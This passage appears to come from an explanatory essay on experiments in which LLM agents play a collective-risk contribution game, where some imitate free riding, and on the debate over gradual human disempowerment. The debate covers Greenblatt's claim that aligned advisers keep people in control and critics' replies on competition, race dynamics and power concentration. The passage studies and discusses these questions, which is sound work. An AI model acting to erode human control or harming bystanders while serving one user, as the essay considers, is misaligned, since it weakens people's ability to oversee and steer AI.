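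Seeing others' choices made agents more likely to imitate them, which spread free riding. On balance, it did not help them reach the threshold, though in theory it could have. All the agents were copies of one small model, so the result may not hold for other models. It is still a reason for an organiser to test a public list of contributions before giving every agent access to it.

People who hand their decisions to artificial agents may do better than these results suggest. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who delegated their play in the collective-risk game reached the target more often. A plausible reason is that people who commit to an agent's rule before the first round can't back out in the last. But a bad rule is just as hard to correct, as Qwen3-235B's missing payments show. Other players may also adjust their payments. When the other five players were copies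 of Grok 4.20, which overpays, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units, about half an equal share.

### Whether good AI advice would keep people in control

Some researchers fear that people will lose influence gradually as they hand over more work and decisions to AI, even if no AI system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that even small, steady improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and governments by making them less dependent on human work and thinking.

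Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that good advice should prevent much of this. He assumes that each AI system is reliably aligned with a particular person. People will then ask these systems what would happen under various ways of running companies and governments. If they learn that an arrangement would leave humans with no power, they will choose another. Greenblatt expects shareholders, directors and officials to do this out of self-interest, without needing to coordinate. But he allowed that problems that only coordination can solve might be different.

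That exception covers most cases in which honest advice to one person favours not contributing. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, answered that even fully aligned personal AI representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, though he said he wasn't certain. For him, the question is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

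Another of the paper's authors points out that companies and states will have AI representatives too, often with far more computing power than personal ones. A company's systems can share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives have to reconcile different goals. On this view, personal representatives would still be worth having but wouldn't be enough.

#### What it costs to keep humans in charge

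Another critic thinks anyone who held back would lose out to competitors. Suppose one organisation lets its AI systems decide everything, and a rival insists that people approve every important decision. If approval takes hours or weeks and the AI systems need only seconds, the rival falls behind, and its leaders may lose their power by following excellent advice.

Greenblatt replies that aligned AI systems could compete just as hard while people keep control over how the gains are used. He worked through a race between two AI companies in which the more careful one is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, caution hardly hurts its chances, and it wins about half the time. If it must first spend a month on alignment work that has an even chance of success, it wins only if it has a lead of more than a month and the work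 succeeds. The chance of both is 1/3 times 1/2, or 1 in 6. Greenblatt regards that loss as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment.

Much depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or continually, as Greenblatt himself noted. If two companies start equal and one loses 10% of its size once, it keeps 47% of their combined size. If it instead falls another 10% behind its rival every year, its share drops to 26% after ten years and 4% after 30. Neither side has good evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

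Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the threat either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people's hands. Greenblatt's argument doesn't rule out that concentration of power, because advisers that help shareholders keep control do nothing for people who own no shares. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant with one user can reduce a bystander's ability to reach their goals, even without malicious intent. The size of this effect depends heavily on the goal the assistant's designers give it, and a more capable assistant isn't always worse for the bystander.

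#### Who decides how much to delegate

The value of good advice depends on how many people face the same decision. Suppose ten million workers each choose whether to delegate most of their work to AI, and refusing would cost each of them $1,000 a year. If human influence over the economy falls smoothly with the number who delegate, one refusal preserves about a ten-millionth of that influence. A well-aligned adviser would have to tell a self-interested worker to delegate. Better alignment wouldn't change that advice, and all ten million workers could receive it.

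A company's board is a more favourable case for Greenblatt. If nine directors vote on whether to hand control to an AI system, each has a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming the other eight are each equally likely to vote either way. Directors who learn that they would lose their power have a strong reason to vote against it. But they control only their own company. If companies that keep human control lose their customers to AI-run rivals, the board must either give up control or lose the business.

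Agreements among a few governments or leading companies could limit that competition. Each participant may be decisive. AI advisers could help by drafting conditional pledges and checking whether the other participants comply. Duvenaud doubts this would always work. He imagines several states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat, and asks whether the diplomats would end the race or compete to commit first.

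The committee example shows why early commitments could be a problem. When the five supporters chose in turn, the first two gained by irrevocably refusing, which left the work to the other three. If five diplomats understand this and can all commit at once, three or more may refuse, in which case the agreement fails. They might avoid that by first agreeing on an order or drawing lots, but each state would have to let its diplomat accept the result.
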